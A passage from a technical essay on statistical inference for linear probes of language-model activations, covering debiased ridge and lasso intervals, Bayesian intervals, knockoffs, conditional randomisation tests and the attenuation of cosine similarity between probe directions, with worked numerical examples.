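The Gaussian min-max theorem justifies the third step. Yehoram Gordon proved the original inequality in 1988, and Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi published a stronger version for convex problems in 2015. In that version, the probability that the original problem's optimal value differs from a number μ by more than t is at most twice the same probability for the simpler problem. The original value therefore converges to μ if the simpler one does. Forcing w to have a different length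 or alignment would raise the simpler value by a fixed amount, so the original fit must have the predicted length and alignment.

Approximate message passing, the algorithm behind the unpenalised theory, gives the same kind of equations by tracking the error of an iterative fit. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) combines it with the min-max comparison to handle losses that may not be convex. The comparison gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable loss, and message passing, started from the solution of the scalar equations, reaches that bound if a stability condition holds. The ridge logistic loss is convex, so the comparison is enough on its own.

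### The check on real embeddings

Real activations are neither Gaussian nor uncorrelated, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the theory's pattern still appears in them. They used 12 settings, covering every combination of two language models, three datasets and two layers. In each setting they trained probes on six fractions of the data, with five random seeds, and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction.

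Gao and colleagues predicted the probe's accuracy by training a second classifier and using its out-of-fold scores in place of the true score. They regressed the probe's score on these out-of-fold scores and put the slope and the residual spread into the accuracy formula, rather than solving the three equations. The median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86 (Spearman) and 0.90 (Pearson).

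These figures are for the penalty that gave the highest Spearman correlation in each setting. The correlations range from 0.60 to 1.00, and their values are consistent with each being computed over six points. With six points, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. Only six of the 12 did, even before correcting for the choice of penalty.

The check supports the accuracy formula, but not any interval for the weights. Accuracy tends to rise with more labels under almost any theory, and predictions that were always ten points too high could still have a perfect correlation. Coverage depends on the size of the error in the weights. Shrinking an interval to 60% of the correct width would reduce its coverage to 76% without changing the accuracy curve.

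### Removing the penalty's bias

Bellec and Zhang (2019), in *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models*, show how to build intervals from a penalised fit. They assume a linear model with Gaussian noise and Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ. Starting from a penalised fit β̂, the debiased estimate is

β̃ = β̂ + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/(n − df).

The degrees of freedom, df, measure how strongly the fitted values follow the labels. If raising an example's label by a small amount ε raises its fitted value by 0.3ε, that example contributes 0.3 to df. For ridge regression, df is the sum of ℓₖ/(ℓₖ + λ), where the ℓₖ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. For unpenalised least squares, df is d.

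We can see why the correction works by applying it to examples the probe has not seen. The residual on each one is the noise plus xᵀ(β − β̂). Averaging x times this residual over many such examples gives Σ(β − β̂), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ recovers β − β̂, the part of β that the fit missed.

Training residuals are smaller than residuals on new examples because the probe was fitted to the training labels. On average, they retain only a fraction 1 − df/n of the missing part, so dividing by n − df instead of n corrects for the loss. Bellec and Zhang derive this correction from Stein's identity for Gaussian variables, which also gives the direction of least squares when the link function is unknown.

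This argument also explains the standard error. The correction is an average over n examples of x times a residual, and the variance of a residual on new data is the test error. For a contrast aᵀβ fixed in advance, the standard error is therefore about

√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) × √(test error/n).

With uncorrelated unit-variance activations and a unit vector a, the first factor is 1. The test error is the noise variance plus the squared prediction error that comes from the weights. We can estimate it without new data by dividing the mean squared training residual by (1 − df/n)², which turns the formula into

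√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) × ‖y − Xβ̂‖/(n − df).

Older theory for sparse models uses the noise variance in place of the test error. That works when the prediction error from estimating the weights vanishes, but this error remains when labels are few and many weights are nonzero.

When n exceeds d, Bellec and Zhang's results hold for any convex penalty. With fewer labels than dimensions, they hold for strongly convex penalties such as ridge. The lasso, which sets many weights to zero, needs extra conditions. Bellec and Zhang prove that the estimate is approximately normal for most directions a, but not for every one.

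For ridge regression, the correction takes an especially simple form. At the ridge solution, Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂) equals nλβ̂, so

β̃ = (I + nλΣ⁻¹/(n − df))β̂.

If the activations are uncorrelated with equal variance, debiasing only multiplies the ridge weights by a constant, which corrects their length but leaves their direction just as noisy. The debiased vector is useful for intervals on individual contrasts, but it isn't a better steering direction.

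### A worked example

Take the earlier example with n = 1,000 labels and the best penalty, λ = 4.1. All these figures are calculated.

The fit uses 470 degrees of freedom, so n − df is 530. The mean squared training residual is 0.265, and dividing it by 0.53² gives a test error of 0.94. A constant prediction would have a test error of 1, so the probe explains only about 6% of the variance on new data, although the true weights would explain half. The standard error is √(0.94/1,000) = 0.031.

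| Target, for a unit direction fixed in advance | True value | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical coordinate | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.36 |
| A direction with cosine 0.3 to the truth | 0.21 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| The true direction itself | 0.71 | 0.037 | 19 |

Tests of individual weights have very little power here. A typical weight has size 0.71/√4,096 = 0.011, about a third of its standard error. A test at the 5% level would reject zero 6.5% of the time, barely more often than if the weight were zero. Detecting such a weight with 80% probability would take about 36,000 labels.

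A preset contrast works much better because it adds up small contributions from thousands of coordinates. The researcher might take it from an earlier dataset, another language or someone else's published direction. A cosine of 0.12 with the true direction, which is still well above chance, would give an 80% probability of detection.

The last row needs a standard error of 0.037 instead of the usual 0.031. Ridge shrinks β̂ towards zero, so most of its error lies along β, where random variation in the activations has a larger effect. The penalised estimate of the contrast in that row is 0.08, and the correction multiplies it by 8.7 to give 0.71. Dividing by n instead of n − df would give only 0.41.

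For yes/no labels, if the true linear score explains half the variance, the best possible accuracy is about 85%, while the ridge probe would classify about 60% of new examples correctly. Real probes trained on 1,000 labels often do better than 60%. A likely reason is that much of their signal lies in a few high-variance directions, which a ridge penalty shrinks least.

The interval's target is the same for every penalty, since the correction removes the penalty's effect. The penalty affects only the width, through the test error. In the limit of a very strong penalty, β̂ is zero and the debiased contrast becomes the average of

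(aᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ)yᵢ

over the n examples, with x and y centred. This is a plain average of n numbers, so an ordinary confidence interval for a mean applies, even if the activations aren't Gaussian. Its target is then the best linear predictor. In the worked example, its standard error for a coordinate is 0.032, only 3% larger than with the best penalty. I would use this version as a check on the ridge-based interval. When the probe predicts well, the ridge version is much better: a test error of 0.3 would cut the standard error to 0.017.

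### Covariance from unlabelled activations

All of these formulas need Σ⁻¹, but the sample covariance of the labelled examples has no inverse when n is below d. Bellec and Zhang cite a theorem showing that if Σ is unknown and the number of nonzero weights grows faster than √n/log d, no method can estimate a contrast with an error of order 1/√n in the worst case. For 1,000 labels and 4,096 dimensions, √n/log d is about 4. When very few weights are nonzero, Σ doesn't have to be known, and Lim, Min and colleagues (2026) construct tests that assume this sparsity in *Honest Inference for High-Dimensional Linear Models*.

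Probing has an advantage over most applications of this theory because inputs are plentiful even when labels are scarce. A probe researcher can run the network on another million unlabelled texts and save the activations. In a medical study, the inputs for another patient can cost as much as the label.

The number of unlabelled examples N must still be well above d. For Gaussian activations, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large on average by a factor of N/(N − d − 1). The table shows this factor for d = 4,096 and how much it shifts the estimate of the 0.71 contrast in the worked example.

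| Unlabelled examples | Average inflation of Σ⁻¹ | Shift in the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.004 | 0.003 |

With 100,000 examples, the shift is smaller than the standard error of 0.037, and dividing by the known factor removes most of the shift. With a million examples, estimating Σ adds almost no error. These counts are of independent examples, so tokens from the same document can't each be counted as one.

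The unlabelled texts must come from the same population as the labelled ones, with the same mix of classes. Suppose half the labelled examples are "yes", but only 1% of the unlabelled texts would be labelled "yes". If the class means are three standard deviations apart, the variance along the line between them is 3.25 in the labelled population and 1.09 in the unlabelled one. The correction along that line would then be about three times too large.

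Network activations are also ill-conditioned (their variance is far larger in some directions than in others), which widens the intervals. If 1% of a unit-length contrast's squared length lies on a component with standard deviation 0.01, that component adds 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to aᵀΣ⁻¹a. The standard error is then about ten times as large as with unit-variance activations. For Gaussian activations, ill-conditioning doesn't worsen the relative error of the estimated covariance, because that error has the same distribution for every Σ.

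The smallest variances may come from rounding rather than from the network. Many researchers store activations in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, which rounds values between 1 and 2 to the nearest 1/128. The rounding error for these values has a standard deviation of about 0.002. A component with a smaller standard deviation than that is mostly rounding noise, yet Σ⁻¹ gives it a very large weight.

One solution, as with the bootstrap, is to keep only the leading principal components. Another is to estimate the pattern Σβ instead of the weights β. For any fixed direction b, bᵀΣβ is the covariance between bᵀx and the label, which a researcher can estimate directly without inverting Σ.

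### Logistic loss and unknown links

Most probes have yes/no labels, which don't follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. *Observable Adjustments in Single-Index Models for Regularized M-Estimators with Bounded p/n* (Bellec, 2022) extends the approach to single-index models with an unknown link, but the inputs still have to be Gaussian. The results cover unpenalised fits and fits with strongly convex penalties, such as ridge-penalised logistic regression.

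The equations for α and σ require the researcher to know the link, and ProbeFrontier and SLOE assume that the logistic model is exactly right. If annotators flip 10% of the labels, the equations change. Bellec replaces the equations' unknown constants with quantities computed from the fitted probe, called "observable adjustments" in the paper's title.

The argument from new and training residuals shows what such an adjustment looks like for a ridge logistic probe with fitted weights w. Residuals are now yᵢ − p̂ᵢ, and the probability p̂ᵢ responds to a change in the score at the rate p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ). The corrected vector is

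w̃ = w + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(y − p̂)/(nv),

with

v = (1/n) tr[D − DX(XᵀDX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀD].

D is the diagonal matrix with entries p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ). The number v is the average rate at which a training residual responds to a change in its example's score, after the probe has refitted. For squared loss, D is the identity matrix and nv is n − df, so this reduces to the earlier formula. The standard error of aᵀw̃ is approximately

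√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) × ‖y − p̂‖/(nv).

Because the link is unknown, the interval is for a multiple of aᵀβ. This is enough to test whether the contrast is zero, but an interval for the direction also requires the length of that multiple. We can estimate the squared length by taking w̃ᵀΣw̃ and subtracting its noise, which is about d‖y − p̂‖²/(nv)².

In the worked example, which uses squared loss, the debiased vector has squared length 4.36. Subtracting the 3.86 due to noise leaves 0.50, the correct value for the signal. This estimate would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The researcher can also use it to estimate the cosine between the debiased vector and the true direction, √(0.50/4.36) = 0.34, without knowing the true direction.

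Bellec proposes estimating this correlation for several penalties or losses and choosing the one with the highest value. A researcher who wants the direction can therefore tune λ for that instead of for validation accuracy. The safest way to keep an interval separate from the tuning is to choose λ on other labelled examples.

Ridge regression on labels coded 0 and 1 is a simpler option covered by the same theory, and the degrees-of-freedom formula applies unchanged. With Gaussian inputs, the weights that ridge regression targets have the same direction as the logistic weights.

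### Bayesian ridge intervals

Bayesian ridge regression gives intervals without any debiasing, and standard software computes them. It starts from a prior in which each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². With noise variance s², the posterior distribution of the weights is normal with covariance

(XᵀX/s² + I/τ²)⁻¹.

Its mean is the ridge estimate with λ = s²/(nτ²).

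*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses this model to predict each neuron's change from one layer to the next, then uses the resulting likelihoods to judge whether a language model answered multiple-choice questions correctly. On Qwen3-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the probability the language model assigned to its chosen answer. A sparse regression on the raw activations also reached 0.829. These scores measure how well each method ranks answers, not whether intervals for the weights contain the true weights.

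In the worked example, the prior that matches the true weights has τ = 0.011. The posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.0104, only 6% smaller than the prior's, so 1,000 labels add little information about any one weight. The 95% Bayesian interval is the ridge estimate plus or minus 0.020, which is a third as wide as the debiased interval. The Bayesian interval's coverage depends heavily on the true weight.

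| True weight | Coverage of the Bayesian interval | Coverage of the debiased interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.011 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.022 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.033 | 0.5% | 95% |

The Bayesian intervals have 95% coverage when averaged over weights drawn from the prior. About 95% of the 4,096 intervals contain their targets, but almost all of the misses are on the largest weights. Picking out the most interesting coordinates and reporting their Bayesian intervals would therefore be a mistake.

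The Bayesian interval does even worse for contrasts fixed in advance. Along the true direction, the interval is about 0.08 ± 0.02, while the true value is 0.71. Under the prior, any such contrast has a standard deviation of only 0.011, so 0.71 is 64 standard deviations from zero. Researchers choose a contrast because they expect it to align with the concept, but the prior gives that alignment almost no probability.

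Bayesian intervals suit predictions better. A new input is effectively a random direction in this example, so a Bayesian interval for its true score has close to 95% coverage on average over new inputs, which is the relevant guarantee for uncertainty about the probe's outputs. For a claim about a named direction, the debiased interval is the one to report.

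## Testing individual neurons and sparse features

Confidence intervals for single weights are rarely useful in the residual stream, but they make more sense for a probe fitted to the neurons of an MLP block or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer vector of features, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' absolute values, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. Some features respond to something a person can name, such as a grammatical structure, so it is reasonable to ask whether a particular feature helps predict a label.

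For these probes, d is the number of neurons or features, so with 500 labels and 16,000 features, δ is only 0.03. If only a few features matter, a researcher can still get intervals for single weights and, unlike with the debiased ridge probe, doesn't need to know the covariance of the inputs. As with any probe, a nonzero weight may mean only that the feature cancels noise in the others.

### How the lasso shrinks weights

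The lasso minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/(2n) + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The lasso's absolute-value penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. If the features have unit variance and are uncorrelated in the sample, the lasso moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than λ.

A common choice for the lasso penalty is λ = σ√(2 log d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is roughly the largest value that chance produces among d irrelevant features. With σ = 1, n = 500 and d = 16,000, λ is 0.197, and the lasso estimates a true weight of 0.3 as about 0.10 on average. The standard error is 0.045, so the bias is more than four standard errors, and an interval centred on the lasso estimate would almost never contain the true weight.

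### The debiased lasso step by step

At the lasso solution, the average product of a selected feature and the residuals has magnitude λ and the same sign as the weight. Adding this average to the estimate undoes the shrinkage, so in the example 0.10 becomes 0.30 again.

Real features are correlated, so the residuals also contain errors from the other weights. The corrected estimate therefore includes a matrix M that separates the features:

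ŵᵘ = ŵ + MXᵀ(y − Xŵ)/n.

If the labels follow a linear model with true weights w, the error of ŵᵘ has two parts:

ŵᵘ − w = MXᵀ(noise)/n + (MΣ̂ − I)(w − ŵ),

where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. For Gaussian noise, the first part is exactly normal given the inputs, with a covariance we can calculate. The second part is leftover bias. It would vanish if M were the inverse of Σ̂, but Σ̂ has no inverse when n is below d.

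There are two common ways to build an approximate inverse. Cun-Hui Zhang and Stephanie Zhang (2014) use a separate lasso to predict feature j from all the others. The residual of that regression is the part of feature j that the others don't explain, and they use it to isolate the weight on j. Javanmard and Montanari (2014), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, choose row j of M, written mⱼ, by solving a convex problem:

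minimise mᵀΣ̂m, with every entry of Σ̂m − eⱼ between −ε and ε.

Here eⱼ has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. The constraint limits the leftover bias, and the minimisation makes the interval as narrow as the constraint allows. The 95% interval is

ŵᵘⱼ ± 1.96 σ̂ √(mⱼᵀΣ̂mⱼ/n).

The estimate σ̂ can come from a version of the lasso that fits the noise level and the weights together. A researcher testing three features chosen in advance needs only three rows of M, so the correction takes little compute even when d is large.

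### How few features the theory allows

The leftover bias in one weight is at most ε times the summed absolute error of the lasso weights. The tolerance ε has to be of order √(log d/n), or the convex problem may have no solution. If s weights are nonzero, the summed error is of order s√(log d/n). The bias is therefore of order s(log d)/n, while the standard error is of order 1/√n. The bias is negligible only if s is much smaller than √n/log d.

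| Labels n | √n/log d for d = 16,000 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 7.3 |
| 50,000 | 23 |

With 500 labels, the theory requires the number of relevant features to be much smaller than 2.3, which allows at most one or two and arguably none. Doubling the number of features allowed takes four times as many labels. The table leaves out the theorem's constants, so it gives only the scale of these limits.

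Suppose ten features matter and the lasso shrinks each weight by 0.197, for a total of 1.97. In their simulations, Javanmard and Montanari set ε to 2√(log d/n), which is 0.28 here. In the worst case, the bias would then be 0.28 × 1.97 = 0.55, or 12 standard errors, but the ten errors would usually partly cancel.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, and autoencoder features can violate this because they are usually zero and occasionally large. A more basic problem is that a rare feature may never be active in the sample, which then contains no information about its weight. For a feature that is active on 0.1% of texts, this happens in 61% of samples of 500 texts.

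### The simulations and their replication

Javanmard and Montanari simulated Gaussian inputs, each correlated at 0.1 with its ten nearest neighbours. All the nonzero weights in a setting had the same size, and the noise had standard deviation 1. They drew new noise 20 times per setting and computed a 95% interval for every weight. Across 12 settings, coverage was 90% to 100% for nonzero weights and 96.6% to 98.2% for zero weights.

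In *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, Smith (2026) repeated six of these settings, all with n = 1,000 and d = 600, using the software's defaults instead of the original tuning.

| Nonzero weights | Original, nonzero | Original, zero | Replication, nonzero | Replication, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of size 0.5 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 10 of size 0.25 | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
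| 10 of size 0.1 | 100% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 30 of size 0.5 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 30 of size 0.25 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| 30 of size 0.1 | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.2% |

The columns for nonzero weights matter most, because an average over all 600 weights would barely change if the intervals failed on ten of them. These columns are also the noisiest, since ten weights and 20 datasets give only 200 intervals, and coverage can easily be off by three percentage points by chance. The original 90.0% is a larger shortfall than that, but it did not recur in the replication.

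Coverage held up with 30 nonzero weights, which is better than the theory guarantees, since √n/log d is only 4.9 at n = 1,000 and d = 600. But the test was easy. There were more labels than inputs, so ordinary least squares would have given exact intervals with an average length of about 0.20 (calculated here), compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for Smith's intervals and 0.18 to 0.21 for the original ones. The input covariance was also well behaved, with eigenvalues between about 0.65 and 2. These results don't show how the intervals would perform with 500 labels and 16,000 features.

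Smith also tested the lasso projection estimator, which follows Zhang and Zhang's approach. It detected 86% of the weights of size 0.1 when there were ten of them and 82% when there were 30. Javanmard and Montanari's method detected 77% and 70%. The lasso projection estimator's false-positive rate was at most 5.1%.

The order reversed on a real dataset, where the task was to predict a bacterium's riboflavin production from 4,088 gene expression levels in 71 samples. Javanmard and Montanari's intervals were the narrowest, and Smith concludes that their method works better with complex correlations. But the true weights are unknown, so the narrow intervals could also have poor coverage. With 71 samples, √n/log d is about 1, which is too small to allow even one relevant gene.

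### Many small weights and near-duplicate features

The lasso sets small weights to zero, so the correction must use M to account for all of them. Suppose 100 features each have a true weight of 0.02, and the lasso sets them all to zero. If Σ̂mⱼ has an entry of 0.05 for each of them, well within the tolerance of 0.28, they add 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the estimate for feature j. This bias of 2.2 standard errors would cut the coverage of a 95% interval to about 39% (calculated here).

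If the weights aren't sparse, the debiased ridge estimate with a covariance from unlabelled activations is safer. In the earlier ridge example with 1,000 labels, the test error was 0.94 and the noise variance was 0.5, so dropping the sparsity assumption would make the intervals 37% wider.

Near-duplicate features widen the intervals because they are collinear. If features A and B have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error for A's weight is seven times as large as for an uncorrelated feature, and reaching the same precision would take 50 times as many labels. The bound on the leftover bias also grows, because it is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is at most 0.01 here.

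Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, simulated this case with 100 examples and 100 features. A had a true weight of 1, and all the other features, including B, had a true weight of 0. Their lasso-based intervals were typically much wider for A and B than for the noise features, and those for A tended to be higher. Ridge intervals for A and B were almost identical and no wider than those for the noise features. The ridge penalty favours splitting the weight equally between A and B, so its intervals are narrow because of the penalty and not because of information in the data.

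The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate than their difference, with a variance of about 1/n compared with 200/n. So if several features seem to track the same thing, it is better to test them as a group.

### Testing a group of features together

Lim and colleagues provide such a test in *Honest Inference for High-Dimensional Linear Models*. "Honest" means that the false-positive rate approaches 5% uniformly over all models that meet the test's conditions, including the least favourable ones. Those conditions still include sparse weights. A 2023 test by Stanislav Anatolyev and Mikkel Sølvsten doesn't need sparsity, but it has to invert XᵀX, so it isn't available when there are fewer labels than inputs (n < d).

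The Wald test, the usual joint test, divides the squared estimates by their estimated variances after accounting for correlations. This requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix for the whole group, which becomes unstable as the group grows. Lim and colleagues add a ridge term to a simpler matrix and compute a critical value that works for both small and large groups. They also allow the noise variance to differ between examples, which matters for labels coded 0 and 1 because their variance p(1 − p) depends on the probability p of a "yes". The model for p must still be linear in the features.

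Their simulations had 200 examples, 100 inputs and five nonzero weights. When they tested a true hypothesis about 25 weights at the 5% level, the main version of their new test gave false positives in 6.6% to 9.7% of runs, compared with 17.7% to 27% for a Wald test that also allows unequal variances. When each hypothesised value was wrong by 0.08, the new test detected the error in 58% to 75% of runs.

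The theory requires the group size to be well below n/(s log d)². With n = 10,000 labels, d = 16,000 features and s = 2 nonzero weights, that bound is about 27. With 500 labels it is just over 1, so a group test doesn't remove the need for labels.

Lim and colleagues applied the test to the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, with sentiment indicators grouped by theme, such as housing or oil, and 4 to 11 indicators in each group. A probe researcher could group autoencoder features the same way, as long as the grouping doesn't use the labels.

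### Coverage for each weight or on average

All these methods are designed to give 95% coverage at every possible value of a weight. Harris and Breheny argue that with thousands of weights it can be reasonable to require only that coverage average 95% across them. The lasso is designed to shrink weights towards zero, and they see little sense in choosing it for that shrinkage and then removing the shrinkage from the intervals.

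Their method starts from the features the lasso selects. For each feature, it estimates the weight by least squares after removing the influence of the other selected features. It then combines this estimate with the prior distribution that the lasso penalty implies, which is sharply peaked at zero, and computes an interval from the result. In simulations with 100 examples and 101 features, its 80% intervals had average coverage of 79.6% when the true weights followed the implied prior and 68.8% in the worst case they tried. As with Bayesian ridge intervals, coverage was high for weights near zero and low for large ones.

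When most weights are zero, average coverage can be high even if the intervals for the nonzero weights usually miss. In one of their settings, ten of the 101 weights were nonzero and average coverage was 91%. If the intervals for the zero weights never missed, the intervals for the other ten would have 9% coverage. With 16,000 features of which ten matter, reporting "exactly zero" for every weight would be right 99.94% of the time. I would therefore use average coverage only to describe a whole list of weights, and require coverage at every possible true value of the weight for any claim about a named feature.

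Harris and Breheny also compared methods on gene expression in the eyes of 120 rats, with 18,975 genes as inputs. The debiased lasso took over six hours, while their method took 1.2 seconds.

| | Debiased lasso | Harris and Breheny's method |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that exclude zero | 989 | 77 |
| Intervals that exclude the lasso's own estimate | 981 | 71 |

The 989 intervals may include many false positives. Even if no gene mattered, exact 95% intervals would exclude zero for about 949 genes, and exact 80% intervals for about 3,800. A third method, selective inference, corrects for the lasso's choice of features and gives intervals only for those features. All 66 intervals it produced here had an infinite upper or lower limit.

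In the follow-up *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso*, Harris and Breheny (2025) propose intervals that are centred on the lasso estimates and still have the right average coverage.

### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

A researcher searching thousands of features usually wants a reliable list more than an interval for each weight. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives in such a list, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits it. Model-X knockoffs, which Emmanuel Candès, Yingying Fan, Lucas Janson and Jinchi Lv developed in 2018, also control this rate. They require a model of the inputs, but not of how the label depends on the inputs.

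1. For every feature, generate a knockoff, an artificial copy made without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one probe to the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute weight on the feature minus the absolute weight on its knockoff.
4. Select every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q.

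The null hypothesis for a feature is that it is independent of the label given the other features. An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. If the model of the inputs is right, the false discovery rate is at most q for any sample size.

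Because of the added 1, the method selects either at least 1/q features or none. At q = 0.1 the minimum is ten, so the method is unsuitable for a concept that depends on only three features.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, so δ was 8. This filter ignores the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it changes the question to whether a feature adds information to the other 511. A lasso-penalised logistic probe on the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs selected 129 features at q = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

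The 10% limit on false positives applies to the average over repeated datasets, so this particular list of 129 features could contain a higher share, contrary to Enkhbayar's reading. Enkhbayar also treats the other 75% of the 512 features as noise, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive, at least 152 more than were negative, which suggests that somewhat more than 129 features carry signal.

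On average, W for the selected features was 5.4 times the absolute W of the rest. Part of that gap is automatic because the features were selected by W. Taking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also treats features with strongly negative W as misleading, but irrelevant features produce such values by chance, and the method relies on this.

The main weakness is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian model of the inputs, although autoencoder features are often exactly zero and, in the usual designs, never negative. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A Gaussian copy of such a feature is easy to tell from the original, which breaks the swapping condition. The 10% guarantee is therefore only approximate, and the size of the error is unknown. The results also come from a single random seed, and new knockoffs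 could give a different list.

Near-duplicate features reduce the method's power. Enkhbayar's construction uses the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to set how far every knockoff can differ from its original. With unit-variance features, one pair with a correlation of 0.99 would force every knockoff to have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The probe could then hardly distinguish any feature from its knockoff, including features outside the pair.

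### The conditional randomisation test

A conditional randomisation test gives a p-value for each of a few features chosen in advance. Candès and colleagues proposed it alongside Model-X knockoffs. It works like the label-permutation test, but it redraws one feature and keeps the labels fixed.

1. Model the distribution of feature j given all the other features. Unlabelled activations are enough for this.
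2. Compute a statistic that measures how much feature j helps to predict the label.
3. Draw a new version of feature j from the model for every example, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and compute the p-value as in the label-permutation test, with draws in place of shuffles.

The redrawn feature keeps its relationship to the other features but has no connection to the label beyond what those features explain. Shuffling feature j would also break its relationship to the other features, so a feature that only correlates with a useful one could look significant.

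The test requires no minimum number of discoveries, and it can use a more realistic model than a Gaussian. For an autoencoder feature, a researcher could first model whether the feature is active and then how strongly it activates.

Refitting a probe for every draw takes a lot of compute. A Bonferroni correction over 16,000 features needs about 320,000 draws per feature, or about five billion fits in total. The researcher can instead fit the probe once without feature j and use the absolute inner product of its residuals with the real or redrawn feature as the test statistic. Each feature then needs only one fit, regardless of the number of draws.

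## Estimating and testing alignment between directions

Suppose two truth probes, one trained on English text and one on French, have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The model might represent truth differently in the two languages, or each probe might have had too few labels. We can't tell which from the cosine alone, because noise can make two estimates of the same direction almost perpendicular.

Researchers use cosines to answer three questions. Here ŵ is a fitted weight vector, w is its concept direction, and ρ is the cosine between them, which I'll call the probe's own alignment.

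| Question | Target quantity | Typical observed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| How close is a fitted probe to its own concept direction? | ρ | None, because w is unknown |
| Do two concepts share a direction? | Cosine between w₁ and w₂ | ρ₁ρ₂ times the target |
| Does a concept match a direction a fixed in advance? | Cosine between w and a | ρ times the target |

### How noise shrinks a cosine

Write each fitted vector as its concept direction plus an error, ŵ₁ = w₁ + e₁ and ŵ₂ = w₂ + e₂. The inner product is then

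ŵ₁ᵀŵ₂ = w₁ᵀw₂ + w₁ᵀe₂ + e₁ᵀw₂ + e₁ᵀe₂.

If the errors are independent with mean zero, the last three terms average zero, so noise doesn't bias the inner product. But it makes both vectors longer, by factors of about 1/ρ₁ and 1/ρ₂, and dividing by these lengths multiplies the cosine by ρ₁ρ₂. Charles Spearman described the same effect in 1904 for correlations between unreliable measurements, and statisticians call it attenuation.

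This is why the two probes of the same concept in the worked example, each with an alignment of 0.31 with the concept's true direction, have a cosine of only 0.31² ≈ 0.10 with each other.

The effect is also large on real activations. For the model whose mean differences agreed at 0.79 in English but only 0.21 in Yoruba, an English and a Yoruba probe fitted to samples of that size would have a cosine of only about √(0.79 × 0.21) = 0.41, even if the two languages shared the same direction.

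Shared examples have the opposite effect. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and each probe has its own 100 positives, but both use the same 100 negatives. The error in the negative average then enters both vectors, and in the worked example it gives them a cosine of 40.96/90.92 = 0.45. If the researcher instead labels one set of texts for both concepts, the errors of the two mean differences are as correlated as the labels. The formulas below therefore need separate examples for each probe.

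### Correcting the cosine with split halves

A probe's own alignment is its cosine with the direction it estimates. To measure this, we can randomly split the probe's labelled examples into two halves, keeping the classes balanced, and fit a new probe to each. The two new probes estimate the same direction with independent errors, so the cosine between them, R, is about the square of a half-sample probe's own alignment.

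The full-sample probe is better than either half. For a difference of class means, doubling the sample halves the squared error. If the full-sample error has squared length N, then

R = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + 2N) and ρ² = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + N).

Eliminating N gives

ρ² = 2R/(1 + R).

In the worked example, R is 0.052, so ρ² = 0.099 and ρ = 0.31, which is the correct own alignment. Dividing the observed cosine between two probes by ρ₁ρ₂ then gives an estimate of the cosine between their concept directions.

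The adjustment for sample size can fail badly for other probes, because their error doesn't always halve when the sample doubles. With almost no penalty, the earlier ridge regression on 4,096 dimensions has an own alignment of 0.41 with 2,000 labels. The formula gives 0.53 for 4,000 labels, but the true value is only 0.15 because n is then close to d. With the best penalty at each size, the formula gives 0.60 and the true value is 0.61 (calculated here).

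We can avoid the adjustment by using half-sample probes throughout. Average the four inner products between a half-sample probe of one concept and a half-sample probe of the other, then divide by

√((ŵ₁ₐᵀŵ₁ᵦ)(ŵ₂ₐᵀŵ₂ᵦ)),

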